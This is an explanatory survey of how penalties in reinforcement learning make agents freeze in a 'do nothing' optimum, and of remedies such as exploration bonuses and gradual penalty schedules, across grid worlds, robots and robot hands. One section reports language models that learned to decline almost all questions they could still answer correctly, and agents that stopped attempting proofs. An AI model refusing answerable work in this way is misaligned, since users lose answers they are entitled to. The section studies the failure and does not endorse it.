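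Reaching the goal earned 1 point. In the version with a penalty, each step off the path subtracted 1/128 of a point, so 128 missteps would cancel the reward for reaching the goal. Malegaonkar and colleagues used PPO to train five kinds of network with memory and one without. They ran each setting ten times, for 20 million steps per run.

Without the penalty, the networks with memory reached the goal in 14 to 20 per cent of test episodes, and the network without memory reached it in 6 per cent. Adding the penalty reduced all of these rates to zero.

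The team then repeated the training with two exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. One, called E3B, pays at every step according to how different the current view is from earlier ones in the episode. The other, NovelD, pays only for first visits within an episode to places more novel than the one the agent has just left. The table gives the share of test episodes in which each network reached the goal, in per cent:

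| Network | No bonus, without → with penalty | E3B, without → with penalty | NovelD, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14 → 0 | 18 → 17 | 18 → 13 |
| LSTM | 14 → 0 | 17 → 17 | 19 → 13 |
| RetNet | 16 → 0 | 56 → 55 | 53 → 57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 → 0 | 63 → 58 | 59 → 59 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 → 0 | 34 → 31 | 30 → 25 |

Both bonuses ended the collapse. With E3B, every network scored within a few points of its result with the same bonus and no penalty. With NovelD, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet also came that close, but the other three networks remained five or six points below their no-penalty results.

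Malegaonkar and colleagues say that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, because a walk with no missteps incurs no penalty. This is slightly too strong, since an agent that can't see the path has to make some missteps to find it. But trying clearly still earns more than doing nothing. By the end of training with the penalty and E3B, GatedDeltaNet succeeded in 63 per cent of episodes and made 7 missteps in each, so it earned 0.63 − 7/128 = 0.58 points before counting the bonus. Even GRU, with 22 per cent success and 14 missteps, earned about 0.11. The frozen agents earned 0, so they were stuck in a local optimum.

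During the collapse, the number of missteps fell to zero and every episode ran to the 128-step limit. The agents never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they had no success to learn from. Yet their policies stayed highly random, and they kept moving among tiles they had learned were safe.

The toy model can't show this, because there the agent can avoid the cost only by no longer varying its action. On the grid, the agent could vary its actions freely as long as it stayed on safe tiles, so a designer who monitored the policy's randomness would have noticed nothing wrong. Rewarding randomness might not have helped either, since the agent could have earned that reward without leaving the safe area.

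### How large a bonus has to be

Averaged over all steps, E3B's bonus was 2.6 times the penalty for a misstep, and NovelD's was only 0.3 times. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus doesn't need to be larger than the penalty to get the agent moving again. The averages don't quite prove this, because NovelD gives a bonus on a minority of steps, and that bonus may have been larger than the penalty when the agent tried something new. If NovelD gave a bonus on one step in ten, for example, each bonus would average three times the penalty.

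Exploration bonuses can also be too small. *PC-MLP* (2021) varied the size of the bonus on the mountain car. With a weak bonus, the agent stayed near the start and minimised its motor penalty, and the paper suggests that the penalty still outweighed the bonus. The difference from the grid may be that an agent there can reach the goal by stepping onto a few new tiles, while the mountain car needs a long series of pushes, each of which is penalised.

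### The role of a free refuge

The collapse did not happen in another of Malegaonkar and colleagues' tasks, in which the agent looked at an object, walked down a corridor and chose the matching object at a junction. Each move carried a penalty of 1/845 of a point. Three of the five networks with memory scored about 50 per cent with or without the penalty, the score expected from guessing. The other two scored lower with the penalty, falling from 76 to 68 per cent and from 86 to 79 per cent.

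Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of any state in this task where the agent can avoid the penalty indefinitely. But their appendix describes a "done" action that carries no penalty, so the agent could apparently have waited without penalty. Another possible reason is that the reward was easy to find, since an agent that walked to the junction and guessed would be right half the time. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

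Older work supports the idea that it matters whether an agent can avoid penalties by doing nothing. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) recounts a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of an agent learning to reach a goal, which compared a reward of 1 at the goal with a penalty of 1 for every step until the agent got there. The penalty made exploration more directed, because the agent tended to avoid actions it had already tried. The agent couldn't escape the penalty by waiting, so the penalty pushed it to look for the goal.

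A safe behaviour can also earn a small reward. In another version of the path task, Malegaonkar and colleagues removed the penalty and gave the agent 0.1/128 of a point whenever it returned to a tile it already knew. Without a bonus, the networks with memory then succeeded only 2 to 7 per cent of the time. The goal was worth 1 point, while returning to known tiles could earn at most about 0.16 points after discounting, but only the smaller reward was available from the start.

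### How the critic can discourage useful actions

Early failures can make a critic underestimate the value of actions that a skilled agent would need. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in simulated traffic, where every car learns at the same time with PPO. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal within about nine seconds, and loses 0.75 for each collision and each time it leaves the road. It can keep driving after a crash, so it may lose points several times in one episode.

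A car that drives at random is much more likely to hit something than to reach its goal. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, the critic can then become too pessimistic, and most of the agent's actions look worse than expected. Training makes those actions, especially strong acceleration, less likely, and the cars learn to stay on the road without heading for their goals.

To see how this works, it helps to look at how a critic scores an action. A simple version of the score, called the advantage, is

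$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $V(s)$ is the critic's estimate for the current situation and $V(s')$ is its estimate for the next one. Suppose that a beginner who drives reaches the goal in 2 per cent of episodes and has one collision in 70 per cent. Its average return is 0.02 − 0.7 × 0.75, or about −0.5. Suppose also that the critic estimates −0.1 for a stationary car, which might still start moving later. With a discount factor of 0.99, pulling away has an advantage of 0.99 × (−0.5) + 0.1, or about −0.4.

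Pulling away therefore counts as a bad action even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The estimate of −0.5 may be accurate for the beginner, but it is far too low for a skilled driver. As the cars pull away less often, the agent gets less practice at driving and the critic gets less data to correct its estimate.

Cornelisse and colleagues recommend enough random exploration for the agent to find some successes early on. Alternatively, the simulator can remove a car when it crashes, without a penalty. Crashing and standing still then both earn 0, so training doesn't favor standing still. Because the maps are small, the cars are likely to reach some goals by accident eventually, and training reinforces the actions that led to them.

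This account comes from practical advice in an appendix, and Cornelisse and colleagues don't report a controlled comparison. Their main training run kept the penalties, let cars continue after a crash and added only a small reward for randomness, but the cars still reached 99.8 per cent of their goals in new scenarios. A crash penalty can therefore lead a critic to predict low returns without making the cars stay still permanently.

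Early penalties can also make an agent stop using a whole type of action. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), an agent learned to attack a simulated computer network. It needed an action called "connect" to move from one machine to another, but most combinations of settings for that action were invalid. When the agent lost 1 point for each invalid choice, it stopped trying "connect" before it learned which settings worked, and it scored 0. Without the penalty it scored 283, and when an invalid choice earned nothing it scored 359.

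### The same collapse in language models

Researchers have found similar behaviour in language models, whose probability of acting can be measured exactly. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points and declining earned 0. To score highest on average, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and decline otherwise.

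The training questions included many that the model usually got wrong, so answering every question lost points on average. Che and colleagues then tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 500 questions that it could answer well. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

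The team also ran a version with no reward signal from the difficult questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. The losses on difficult questions had therefore made the model stop answering easy ones. This can happen because the same network handles both kinds of question, so an update that makes the model less likely to answer one kind can also make it less likely to answer the other.

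Once a model has stopped answering, it is hard to start again. If it answers with probability $p$, and an answer is worth $m$ points on average, the push towards answering is proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\,m$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.008 at $p = 0.008$, where even a question well worth answering has little effect on the policy. Developers often add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues show that this pull contains the same factor, so it weakens too. At the end of training, they measured a reward gradient of 0 in the collapsed model and 108 in the comparison run.

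The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates. It recovered between updates 6,300 and 7,900, though the model still declined some questions. Che and colleagues built their training mixtures so that answering everything would lose points, and a mixture with more easy questions might not cause a collapse.

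*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a related problem in language models that carry out tasks. The paper uses a method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt fails, they all get the same task reward, so the model learns nothing from it. A penalty may still differ between attempts, so it can become the only thing the model learns from.

Li and Shi tested this with a 30-billion-parameter model learning to write mathematical proofs. When the only signal was a penalty for steps that caused errors, success fell to almost zero in all three runs. Not trying was the best policy, because proving something earned no reward. They then added credit for progress, so attempting a proof could earn reward. Two of the three runs still collapsed, but the third reached full success, which shows that the model could learn the task under this reward.

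Penalties made models passive in only some of Li and Shi's experiments. In one exception, they trained a model to carry out tasks by typing computer commands and penalised destructive ones. Compared with training on task success alone, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13. The success rate was roughly 10 per cent either way. Their full method keeps the reward for success, gives credit for following the rules and starts with a few examples of good behaviour, so the model can learn what to do as well as what to avoid.

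## Energy and motion costs in walking robots, and raising them gradually

For a four-legged robot, doing nothing usually means standing still, and some robots can do that before they have learned anything. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a policy in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and then ran it on the real machine. Their network sets target positions for the joints. They point out that such a policy stands from the start, whereas one that sets torques directly keeps falling over at first. Their robot therefore began training close to the do-nothing policy.

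The robot learned to move unnaturally when the penalties on joint torque and joint speed were low, and to stand still when they were high. Hwangbo and colleagues explain that standing is already a good local minimum when motion is heavily penalised. (They minimise a cost function instead of maximising reward, so their local minimum is a local optimum in the sense used here.) They solved this by starting with weak penalties and strengthening them during training, and several later teams copied the method.

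### The same failure on the A1 and the Solo12

One of those teams was Kumar and colleagues, whose A1 stayed in place under its full ten-term reward. These are the terms and their weights:

| Term | Quantity | Weight | Starts small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | Speed, counted up to 0.35 m/s | +20 | No |
| Drift and turning | Squared sideways speed plus squared turning speed | −21 | No |
| Work | Torque times joint movement | −0.002 | Yes |
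| Ground impact | Squared change in foot forces | −0.02 | Yes |
| Torque change | Squared change in joint torques | −0.001 | Yes |
| Command size | Squared joint commands | −0.07 | Yes |
| Joint speed | Squared joint speeds | −0.002 | Yes |
| Tilt | Squared roll and pitch | −1.5 | Yes |
| Bouncing | Squared vertical speed | −2.0 | Yes |
| Foot slip | Squared speed of feet on the ground | −0.8 | Yes |

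The weights alone are a poor guide to which penalties matter, because the quantities they multiply differ so much in size. In simulation tests, the trained robot averaged 5.22 points a step from the first two terms. Its squared torque changes averaged 92.85 and its squared changes in foot force averaged 4.27. After weighting, those two penalties together subtracted only about 0.18 points.

The other six penalties would have to total about 5 points a step before standing still scored as well as walking. The joint-speed penalty alone would reach that only if all 12 joints constantly turned at more than two revolutions a second. So standing in place was very probably a local optimum, and the reward itself was sound.

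The supplement to the same paper instead says that the robot "learns to fall". Either outcome makes sense under a reward like this, because if almost every step loses points, the robot can limit its losses by keeping still or by ending the episode early. Survival bonuses and clipped rewards are aimed more directly at stopping the robot from ending the episode early.

In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) also saw a robot stand still, this time a small, low-cost one with an open design. Their task reward is proportional to $\exp(-\text{error}^2)$, where the error is the difference between commanded and actual velocity. When the command is half a metre per second straight ahead, a stationary robot still receives 78 per cent of the maximum task reward. They report that the agent may learn to neglect this reward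 and stand still, because doing so keeps several penalties low at once.

### A robot that stood still and then walked

Sometimes the robot gets past this stage without help. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained the same A1 with a single effort penalty, on mechanical power. Leaving out two small terms for drifting and turning, their reward is

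$$r = 20\,v^* - 20\,|v - v^*| - 0.04\,P$$

where $v$ is the forward speed, $v^*$ the target speed and $P$ the power, which is torque times joint speed added up over the 12 motors. The first term is a survival bonus. For a stationary robot it exactly cancels the second term, and the power is zero, so standing still earns 0.

Below the target speed the formula simplifies to $20v - 0.04P$. A gait that uses $E$ joules per metre has a power of $Ev$, so it earns

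$$v\,(20 - 0.04\,E)$$

Moving therefore earns more reward than standing still whenever the gait uses less than 500 joules per metre. The trained walking gait used 30.7 joules per metre, about one-sixteenth of that limit, assuming the reported figures are in joules.

Fu and colleagues report that their robot had learned to stand still with minimal energy use by around epoch 500 of 15,000, and that it then started walking, using slightly more energy. They used an energy weight of 0.04 in all their experiments. Someone who stopped the run at epoch 500 could have wrongly concluded that the reward did not work.

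The penalties are the clearest difference that could explain why this robot started walking while the one in *RMA* stayed in place. Both rewards give 20 points per metre per second of forward speed, up to a limit, and both teams kept the spread of the random actions from shrinking below 0.2, so neither policy could stop exploring altogether. But Kumar and colleagues separately penalised the jerking joints, slips, bounces and ground impacts of early, clumsy movements, while Fu and colleagues penalised only the power. The two rewards also differ in other ways, including the survival bonus, so the penalties may not be the whole explanation. The frozen robot might also have walked eventually. Kumar and colleagues write that without small early penalties it is "unable to learn to walk quickly", which does not rule out learning to walk slowly.

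An older project also managed with a fixed weight. *Sim-to-Real* (2018) rewards Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, for the distance it covers and subtracts 0.008 points per joule. By the same calculation, moving earns a net reward if the gait uses less than 125 joules per metre. The paper describes the learning algorithm as robust to a wide range of weights, so the team did not tune this one.

When Fu and colleagues left out the effort penalty, every policy tapped its feet at high frequency, which can burn out a real robot's motors. They also found that torque, changes in torque, foot slip and joint speed all fell during training as by-products of saving energy, though their reward penalised none of them directly. A designer who worries that a robot will learn to stand still can therefore try removing overlapping penalties before adding a schedule.

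### Raising the penalties by a formula

Hwangbo and colleagues multiply every cost by a factor $k$, except the cost for the task itself. For walking, the task cost is the error in the robot's velocity. For getting up after a fall, which they trained separately, it is the error in the body's orientation. After each training iteration they update the factor:

$$k_{j+1} = k_j^{\,0.997}$$

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly below 1 makes it slightly larger, so $k$ rises towards 1 but never passes it. After $j$ iterations it equals $k_0$ raised to the power $0.997^j$, which amounts to taking the square root of $k$ about every 231 iterations.

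Hwangbo and colleagues started at 0.3. Kumar and colleagues used the same rule but started at 0.03 and applied it to the last eight of their ten terms.

| Iteration | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The schedule affects only a small part of a long run. The penalties start at 3 per cent of full size and reach 90 per cent after about 1,170 iterations. Kumar and colleagues trained for 15,000, so the robot spent more than nine-tenths of its training under nearly full penalties. This short increase is enough if the only purpose is to get the robot past the first stage. A robot that already walks would lose a lot of task reward by stopping, much like the skilled agent in the one-action example, which kept acting under a higher penalty that made a beginner stop.

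Hwangbo and colleagues say the designer should choose a starting value low enough to prevent the initial tendency to stand still, and that it is easy to tune by watching the first hundred iterations. This works because $k$ changes little in that time, from 0.30 to 0.41 or from 0.03 to 0.07 depending on where it starts, so the short run mostly tests the starting penalties. If the robot settles into standing, the designer lowers the starting value and tries again. Kumar and colleagues' training took about 24 hours for 15,000 iterations, and at that pace each attempt would take about ten minutes.

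The task reward or the robot's speed is a better measure of progress than the total return, which also rises while a robot is learning to stop moving.

Starting too low costs much less than starting too high. Going from 0.3 to 0.03 delays the 90 per cent mark by about 360 iterations, and going on to 0.003 delays it by only another 170 or so. (A start of exactly zero would not work with this rule, since zero to any positive power is still zero.)

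Hwangbo and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.997 so that $k$ would be close to 1, or at least around 0.9, when training finished. Following the same random commands, the resulting policy averaged 8.23 newton-metres of torque and 78 watts of mechanical power, compared with 11.7 newton-metres and 97 watts for the best earlier controller on the same robot. This shows that a policy trained this way can end up efficient, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, because the earlier controller did not come from reinforcement learning.

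### A comparison with and without the schedule

Aractingi and colleagues isolated the effect of raising the penalties gradually. They trained some robots with penalties multiplied by a factor that rose linearly from 0 to 1, and others with the full penalties from the start, with three runs for each version. The runs with the gradual increase learned faster, ended with a higher average reward and differed less from one another. The robots trained with full penalties from the start kept their penalties low but followed the velocity commands poorly.

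Early in training, this comparison is not quite fair, because weaker penalties automatically raise the reward. By the end, the factor has reached 1 and both groups are scored by the same formula. The higher final reward therefore suggests, as in Freitag and colleagues' manipulation tests, that ordinary training had got stuck in a local optimum.

Two other versions in the same experiment help explain why. In one, the team removed the penalties. The robots then followed commands as well as the tracking reward could measure, but their average score under the full formula, penalties included, was very low. So a robot that has learned only to follow commands still has much to improve, and the rising penalties have to produce that improvement.

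In the other version, the penalties rose as usual, but the robots trained on rough ground from the beginning instead of only near the end. They incurred low penalties and tracked poorly, much as they did without a penalty schedule. This is consistent with the break-even point. Rough ground makes early walking less successful, so the robot gets less task reward for each unit of effort, and even a small penalty can outweigh that reward.

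For the same reason, it is hard to say how much of the success in other projects came from the penalties. Those projects also made the early task easier in other ways. Hwangbo and colleagues used their factor to increase the disturbances during training as well as the costs. Kumar and colleagues gradually widened variation in mass, friction and motor strength. Aractingi and colleagues found it better to raise sensor noise on a separate, slower schedule, and began with low commanded speeds.

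### Tying the penalties to the robot's progress

Hwangbo and colleagues suspected that many other rising rules would work about as well as their power rule, and the linear schedule on the Solo12 supports that. A linear schedule can start at zero and rises at a constant rate, while the power rule rises slowly when $k$ is low, fastest when $k$ is about 0.37, and slowly again near 1. At its fastest, the power rule adds 0.0011 per iteration, about ten times the rate of a linear schedule over the Solo12's 10,000 iterations.

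Both rules raise the penalties based on the number of iterations, regardless of what the robot has learned. The amount of experience in an iteration also varies between projects. Kumar and colleagues collected 80,000 steps per iteration, while Aractingi and colleagues collected 30,000. Someone who copies a schedule from one project to another may therefore give the robot far less practice before the penalties grow.

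The alternative is to adjust the penalties according to the robot's measured progress. In *GeCCo*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained ANYmal to place its feet on a series of targets. Each episode consists of stages, each with a new set of targets. The robot moves up a difficulty level if it completes at least ten stages and down a level if it completes fewer than five. The penalties for wrong footholds and for breaking correct ones start at zero and grow in proportion to the level. A robot that drops a level therefore faces weaker penalties again, which cannot happen under a fixed schedule.

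*GeCCo* uses the idea somewhat differently. Its energy penalty stays at full size throughout, and Atanassov and colleagues do not report a robot that froze. They give another reason for treating wrong footholds gently. When a new target appears, a correctly placed foot immediately becomes wrong, which would bring a large penalty before the robot could react. They also end an episode if the robot makes no progress for eight seconds. Without that rule, a stationary robot could keep collecting the rewards for staying alive and keeping its body at the right height.

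For some complicated bodies, it would be hard to guess in advance when to raise the penalty and by how much. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, trained simulated humans driven by 18 to 90 muscles. An effort penalty strong enough to produce economical walking later in training made performance collapse when they applied it from the start. So they started the effort weight at zero and adjusted it after every episode, using a running average of the task return.

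If the average is below a chosen threshold, the algorithm lowers the weight by a small step. If the average has been above the threshold for most of the recent past, the algorithm raises the weight by the same step. If the average has only just risen above the threshold, the algorithm leaves the weight unchanged and shrinks the step, so later changes are smaller. The algorithm thus keeps testing how much effort the walker can save and still walk. The idea comes from constrained optimisation, which treats good task performance as a requirement.

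The same settings worked for four body models in two simulators. For the more complex bodies, the effort weight rose more slowly and levelled off at a lower value, so a single fixed schedule would have suited some of them badly. Schumacher and colleagues also tried a constant weight, which produced movements less like those of real people. With their method, the designer still has to choose the threshold, and if it is too low, the weight will keep rising while the walking gets worse.

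Changing the reward during training causes a problem for algorithms that reuse stored experience, because a step recorded early on would carry the small penalty that applied at the time. Schumacher and colleagues solve this by leaving the effort cost out of the stored reward and calculating it with the current weight whenever the algorithm reuses the step. PPO mostly avoids the problem because it discards its data after each round of updates, although its critic still has to adjust to the new penalties.

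### Penalties in recent humanoid training

Developers of humanoid robots now use progress-based schedules in very short training runs. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, on one graphics card. Their reward has fewer than ten terms, while many humanoid rewards have more than twenty. All the penalties grow as the average episode gets longer, and the researchers say this makes exploration considerably simpler. The code is public in the Holosoma repository.

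An episode ends when a body part other than the feet touches the ground, so episode length measures how well the robot avoids falling. This is a sensible first measure for a humanoid, because even standing takes some skill. But a robot that stands still also survives for the full 20 seconds. The schedule would then raise the penalties to full size, when they should stay small so that the robot can learn to move. Seo and colleagues report no such freezing, and their robots learned to follow speed commands. A designer who ran into it could tie the penalties to distance or tracking accuracy instead.

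A penalty can also start large and fade away. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) begins training with gravity tilted to help the robot along, as if it were walking downhill. An extra penalty discourages the motors from doing work that gravity could do. Both the tilt and the extra penalty disappear during training, while the ordinary walking reward stays in place. Gravity supplies some of the effort at first, so early movement should be easier than usual. As a precaution, one of the extra rewards has a lower limit, so the robot gets nothing from it for standing still or moving the wrong way.

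*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adjusts the weights on a much shorter timescale. In its experiments with a simulated Unitree B1, another four-legged robot, the weights on the task reward and on body roll rise and fall twice in 50 time steps, during which the robot completes two gait cycles. The balance between task and penalty therefore changes within each stride as well as over training. Training on the task reward alone did badly here too. The robot tilted by more than 30 degrees and had an estimated 85 per cent chance of violating the limits.

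### What gradual penalties cannot fix

If doing nothing is the global optimum under the full penalties, a schedule only postpones the problem. Suppose a designer raised Fu and colleagues' energy weight from 0.04 to 1 and introduced it gradually with the power rule, starting at 0.03. A gait that uses 30.7 joules per metre scores higher than standing still as long as the current weight is below 20/30.7, or 0.65. After about 700 iterations, the weight would pass that point, and the robot would score higher by slowing down, and highest by stopping, unless it could find a gait that used less than 20 joules per metre. A test at iteration 600 would miss the problem because walking would still score higher than stopping.

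In practice, a heavier penalty often makes performance worse well before it stops the robot. Aractingi and colleagues varied the weight on power loss and measured the results at a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second:

| Weight on power loss | Power (watts) | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

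A weight of 4 cuts power use by more than 40 per cent with a modest loss of accuracy. Aractingi and colleagues write that training fails at weights above 10, but the error of the policy trained at 20 shows that it had not learned to stand still, since a stationary robot would have had an error of 1.5 metres per second.

A schedule that rises too fast can bring back the original failure, because the penalties reach full size before the robot can walk. Small changes to the exponent have large effects. With an exponent of 0.99 instead of 0.997, a starting value of 0.03 would reach 0.28 after a hundred iterations instead of 0.07. The penalties would then grow ninefold during the short test of the starting value, making it a poor test of that value.

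If the schedule rises too slowly, the robot keeps the rough movements that the penalties were supposed to remove. A run that started with $k$ at 0.03 and stopped after 500 iterations would end with the penalties at 46 per cent of their intended size. The designer could blame the rough movements on a penalty weight that was too small and increase it, when the robot only needed more training. Recording $k$ next to the return makes this mistake easy to spot.

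The right final weights also depend on the learning algorithm. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, found that a reward tuned for PPO gave the G1 a natural walk with PPO, but abrupt arm movements with their own algorithm, which learns from stored experience. They strengthened the penalties, and their algorithm then produced a smooth gait. When they trained PPO with the stronger penalties, it learned slowly and its final walk was too slow to be useful. If the smooth gait also had the higher return under those penalties, PPO was stuck in a local optimum. Seo and colleagues compare the gaits but not the returns, so PPO's slow walk may equally have had the higher return.

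### Waiting, then sprinting

A robot can also learn to stand still for most of an episode and move only at the end. This happened in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, where ANYmal had to reach a target within six seconds. The penalties apply throughout the episode, but the task reward depends only on how close the robot is to the target during the last second, so that the robot can choose its own path and pace.

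Because discounting shrinks later penalties, the policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run fast towards the target. As a made-up example, suppose the task reward begins after 250 steps and the discount factor is 0.99. Walking to the target takes 100 steps at a penalty of 1 point per step, while sprinting takes 50 steps at 2.5 points per step.

| Plan | Total penalty | Discounted penalty |
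|---|---|---|
| Walk at once, then wait at the target | 100 | 63 |
| Wait 150 steps, then walk | 100 | 14 |
| Wait 200 steps, then sprint | 125 | 13 |

The robot arrives in time under all three plans, so the task reward is the same. Waiting and then sprinting uses the most effort but has the smallest discounted penalty. Raising the penalties gradually would not help, since this is the best of the three plans at any penalty size. The robot is maximising its discounted return correctly, but the designers cared about the energy it would use, which is not discounted.

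They fixed this by subtracting a small amount from the reward at every step on which the robot moves slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. Standing still is then penalised unless the robot is already near the target.

They had the opposite problem at the start of training, when a robot moving at random would rarely be near the target in the last second. They added a temporary reward for moving in the right direction at any speed, and removed it once the task reward reached half its maximum. Like weak early penalties, this makes the first useful movements worthwhile. The reward at the end of the episode was still hard for the critic to predict, and a different random seed could still make a run fail.

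## Contact penalties in robot manipulation

A walking robot penalised for effort can still earn some task reward from a small, low-effort step. A robot hand penalised for contact has no comparable way to start, because it can't grasp, press or turn an object without touching it. Any policy that avoids the penalty entirely therefore earns no task reward. The do-nothing policy in this case may still move the hand a lot, as long as the fingers stay off the object.

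Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in simulation and on a real robot hand, the Shadow Dexterous Hand. It has five fingers with touch sensors in the tips, and its 20 motors pull on tendons, which makes it prone to wear. Its task was to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. Success earned 1 point and ended the episode. With this reward alone, the simulated hand learned quickly but hit the block hard.

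Huang and colleagues penalised impacts instead of limiting the motors' torque. A torque limit would have been simpler, but some tasks, such as hammering a nail, need a brief burst of force.

### The impact penalty

They define impact as the increase in sensed force $f$ from one step to the next:

$$m_t = \max(0,\; f_{t+1} - f_t)$$

A finger that pushes steadily at 20 newtons incurs no penalty once the force has built up. The penalty also forgives small impacts, by multiplying each one by an S-shaped function (a sigmoid) that rises from 0 to 1. With the published settings, an impact of $m$ newtons at one fingertip subtracts

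$$\frac{m}{1 + e^{-2(m-2)}}$$

| Impact (newtons) | Share that counts | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 88% | 2.64 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 4.99 |

A finger that goes from 0 to 5 newtons in a single step scores 1 − 4.99 = −3.99 points. If it builds up the force in ten equal steps, which takes half a second at the hand's 20 actions per second, the penalties add up to 0.24 and it scores 0.76. Three equal steps score −0.70 and four score 0.09, so the break-even point is a press that lasts about a fifth of a second. (These figures ignore discounting.)

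A gentle press therefore scores higher than the 0 points for touching nothing. But policies trained on the task reward and the impact penalty together reliably learned to avoid all contact. Huang and colleagues explain that the hand incurred the penalty before it had ever earned the task reward. This made avoiding contact a local optimum.

### Curiosity about the penalty

Their remedy is a bonus for mild contacts whose penalty the agent failed to predict. While the policy trains, five neural networks learn to predict the impact penalty from the current state and action. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the method combines the five outputs into one normal distribution. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability density that this distribution assigns to the actual penalty, so it is large when the prediction was far off.

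The method then calculates a weight $a$, close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. Where the hand would have received the penalty $r^f$ (a negative number), it now receives

$$a \times \text{surprise} + (1 - a)\, r^f$$

Suppose the surprise is 1 and the weight follows the same kind of sigmoid, centred on a penalty of 2 points. For an impact of 0.5 newtons, $a$ is 0.98, and the hand gains about 0.98 points instead of losing 0.02. For an impact of 5 newtons, $a$ is 0.003, and the hand still loses about 5 points. Without the weight, the hand could earn a large bonus for a violent blow just because it was unexpected.

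The agent receives the bonus only when it also receives a penalty, so waving its fingers in the air earns no bonus. The bonus shrinks as the predictions improve, and under the formula it can become negative, because a probability density can exceed 1. In simulation, the bonus began only after 20,000 training steps, to give the predictor time to become accurate. By then the agent may already have started avoiding contact, in which case the bonus had to reverse that behavior.

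Huang and colleagues compared this with general curiosity, which rewards any surprise about the next joint positions, speeds and touch readings. When they trained the hand with no task reward, general curiosity alone led to maximum impacts of 5 to 15 newtons per episode. Adding the impact penalty reduced these to between 0 and 5 newtons with either kind of curiosity. But with general curiosity, the hand mostly explored unusual finger positions and touched little, while curiosity about penalties led it to touch the block more, and gently. A hand with 24 degrees of freedom can produce many surprises without contact, and therefore without a penalty. The exploration bonuses that ended the freezing in grid worlds avoided this problem because an agent could collect them only by moving through the maze it had to solve.

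### Results on ordinary and fragile blocks

A second task used a fragile block. Success earned 5 points, but an impact above 3 newtons broke the block, cost 0.5 points and ended the episode. The table summarises the simulation results, with five runs per setting:

| Reward | Ordinary block | Fragile block |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learned quickly, with hard impacts | Did not learn |
| With impact penalty | Avoided contact | Better than task reward only |
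| With impact penalty and general curiosity | Avoided contact | Better than task reward only |
| With impact penalty and curiosity about penalties | Learned as quickly as with task reward only, with low impacts | Learned fastest |

The impact penalty stopped the hand from learning with the ordinary block but helped it with the fragile one. Huang and colleagues explain that a hand trained only on the task reward broke the fragile block a few times and learned to avoid it. The task reward couldn't guide the hand to a gentler touch because it deducted 0.5 points for both a 4-newton blow and a 10-newton blow, while the impact penalty distinguishes between them.

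The larger reward probably helped too. Even a finger that reaches 5 newtons in just two steps of 2.5 incurs only 3.7 points in penalties, for a net gain of 1.3 points with the fragile block. The same press loses 2.7 points with the ordinary block. Almost any press that left the fragile block intact was therefore already better than doing nothing.

On the real hand, with three runs per setting, only the version with no penalty and the version with curiosity about penalties learned to press the ordinary block. The curiosity version also learned the fragile task most consistently. These simple, one-block tasks isolate the problem well but don't show whether the remedy works for grasping or assembly.

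*ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on bonuses that reward errors in force prediction. Fingers make and break contact abruptly, so forces are hard to predict and the bonus becomes noisy. Over seven simulated tasks, an earlier method using such a bonus averaged 56 per cent success, slightly below the 58 per cent for the task reward alone. ContactExplorer averaged 86 per cent. It counts which finger has touched which part of the object, rewards new combinations, and draws the fingers towards parts they have rarely touched. On one task, retrieving an object from a walled space, it reached 88 per cent while every other method scored zero.

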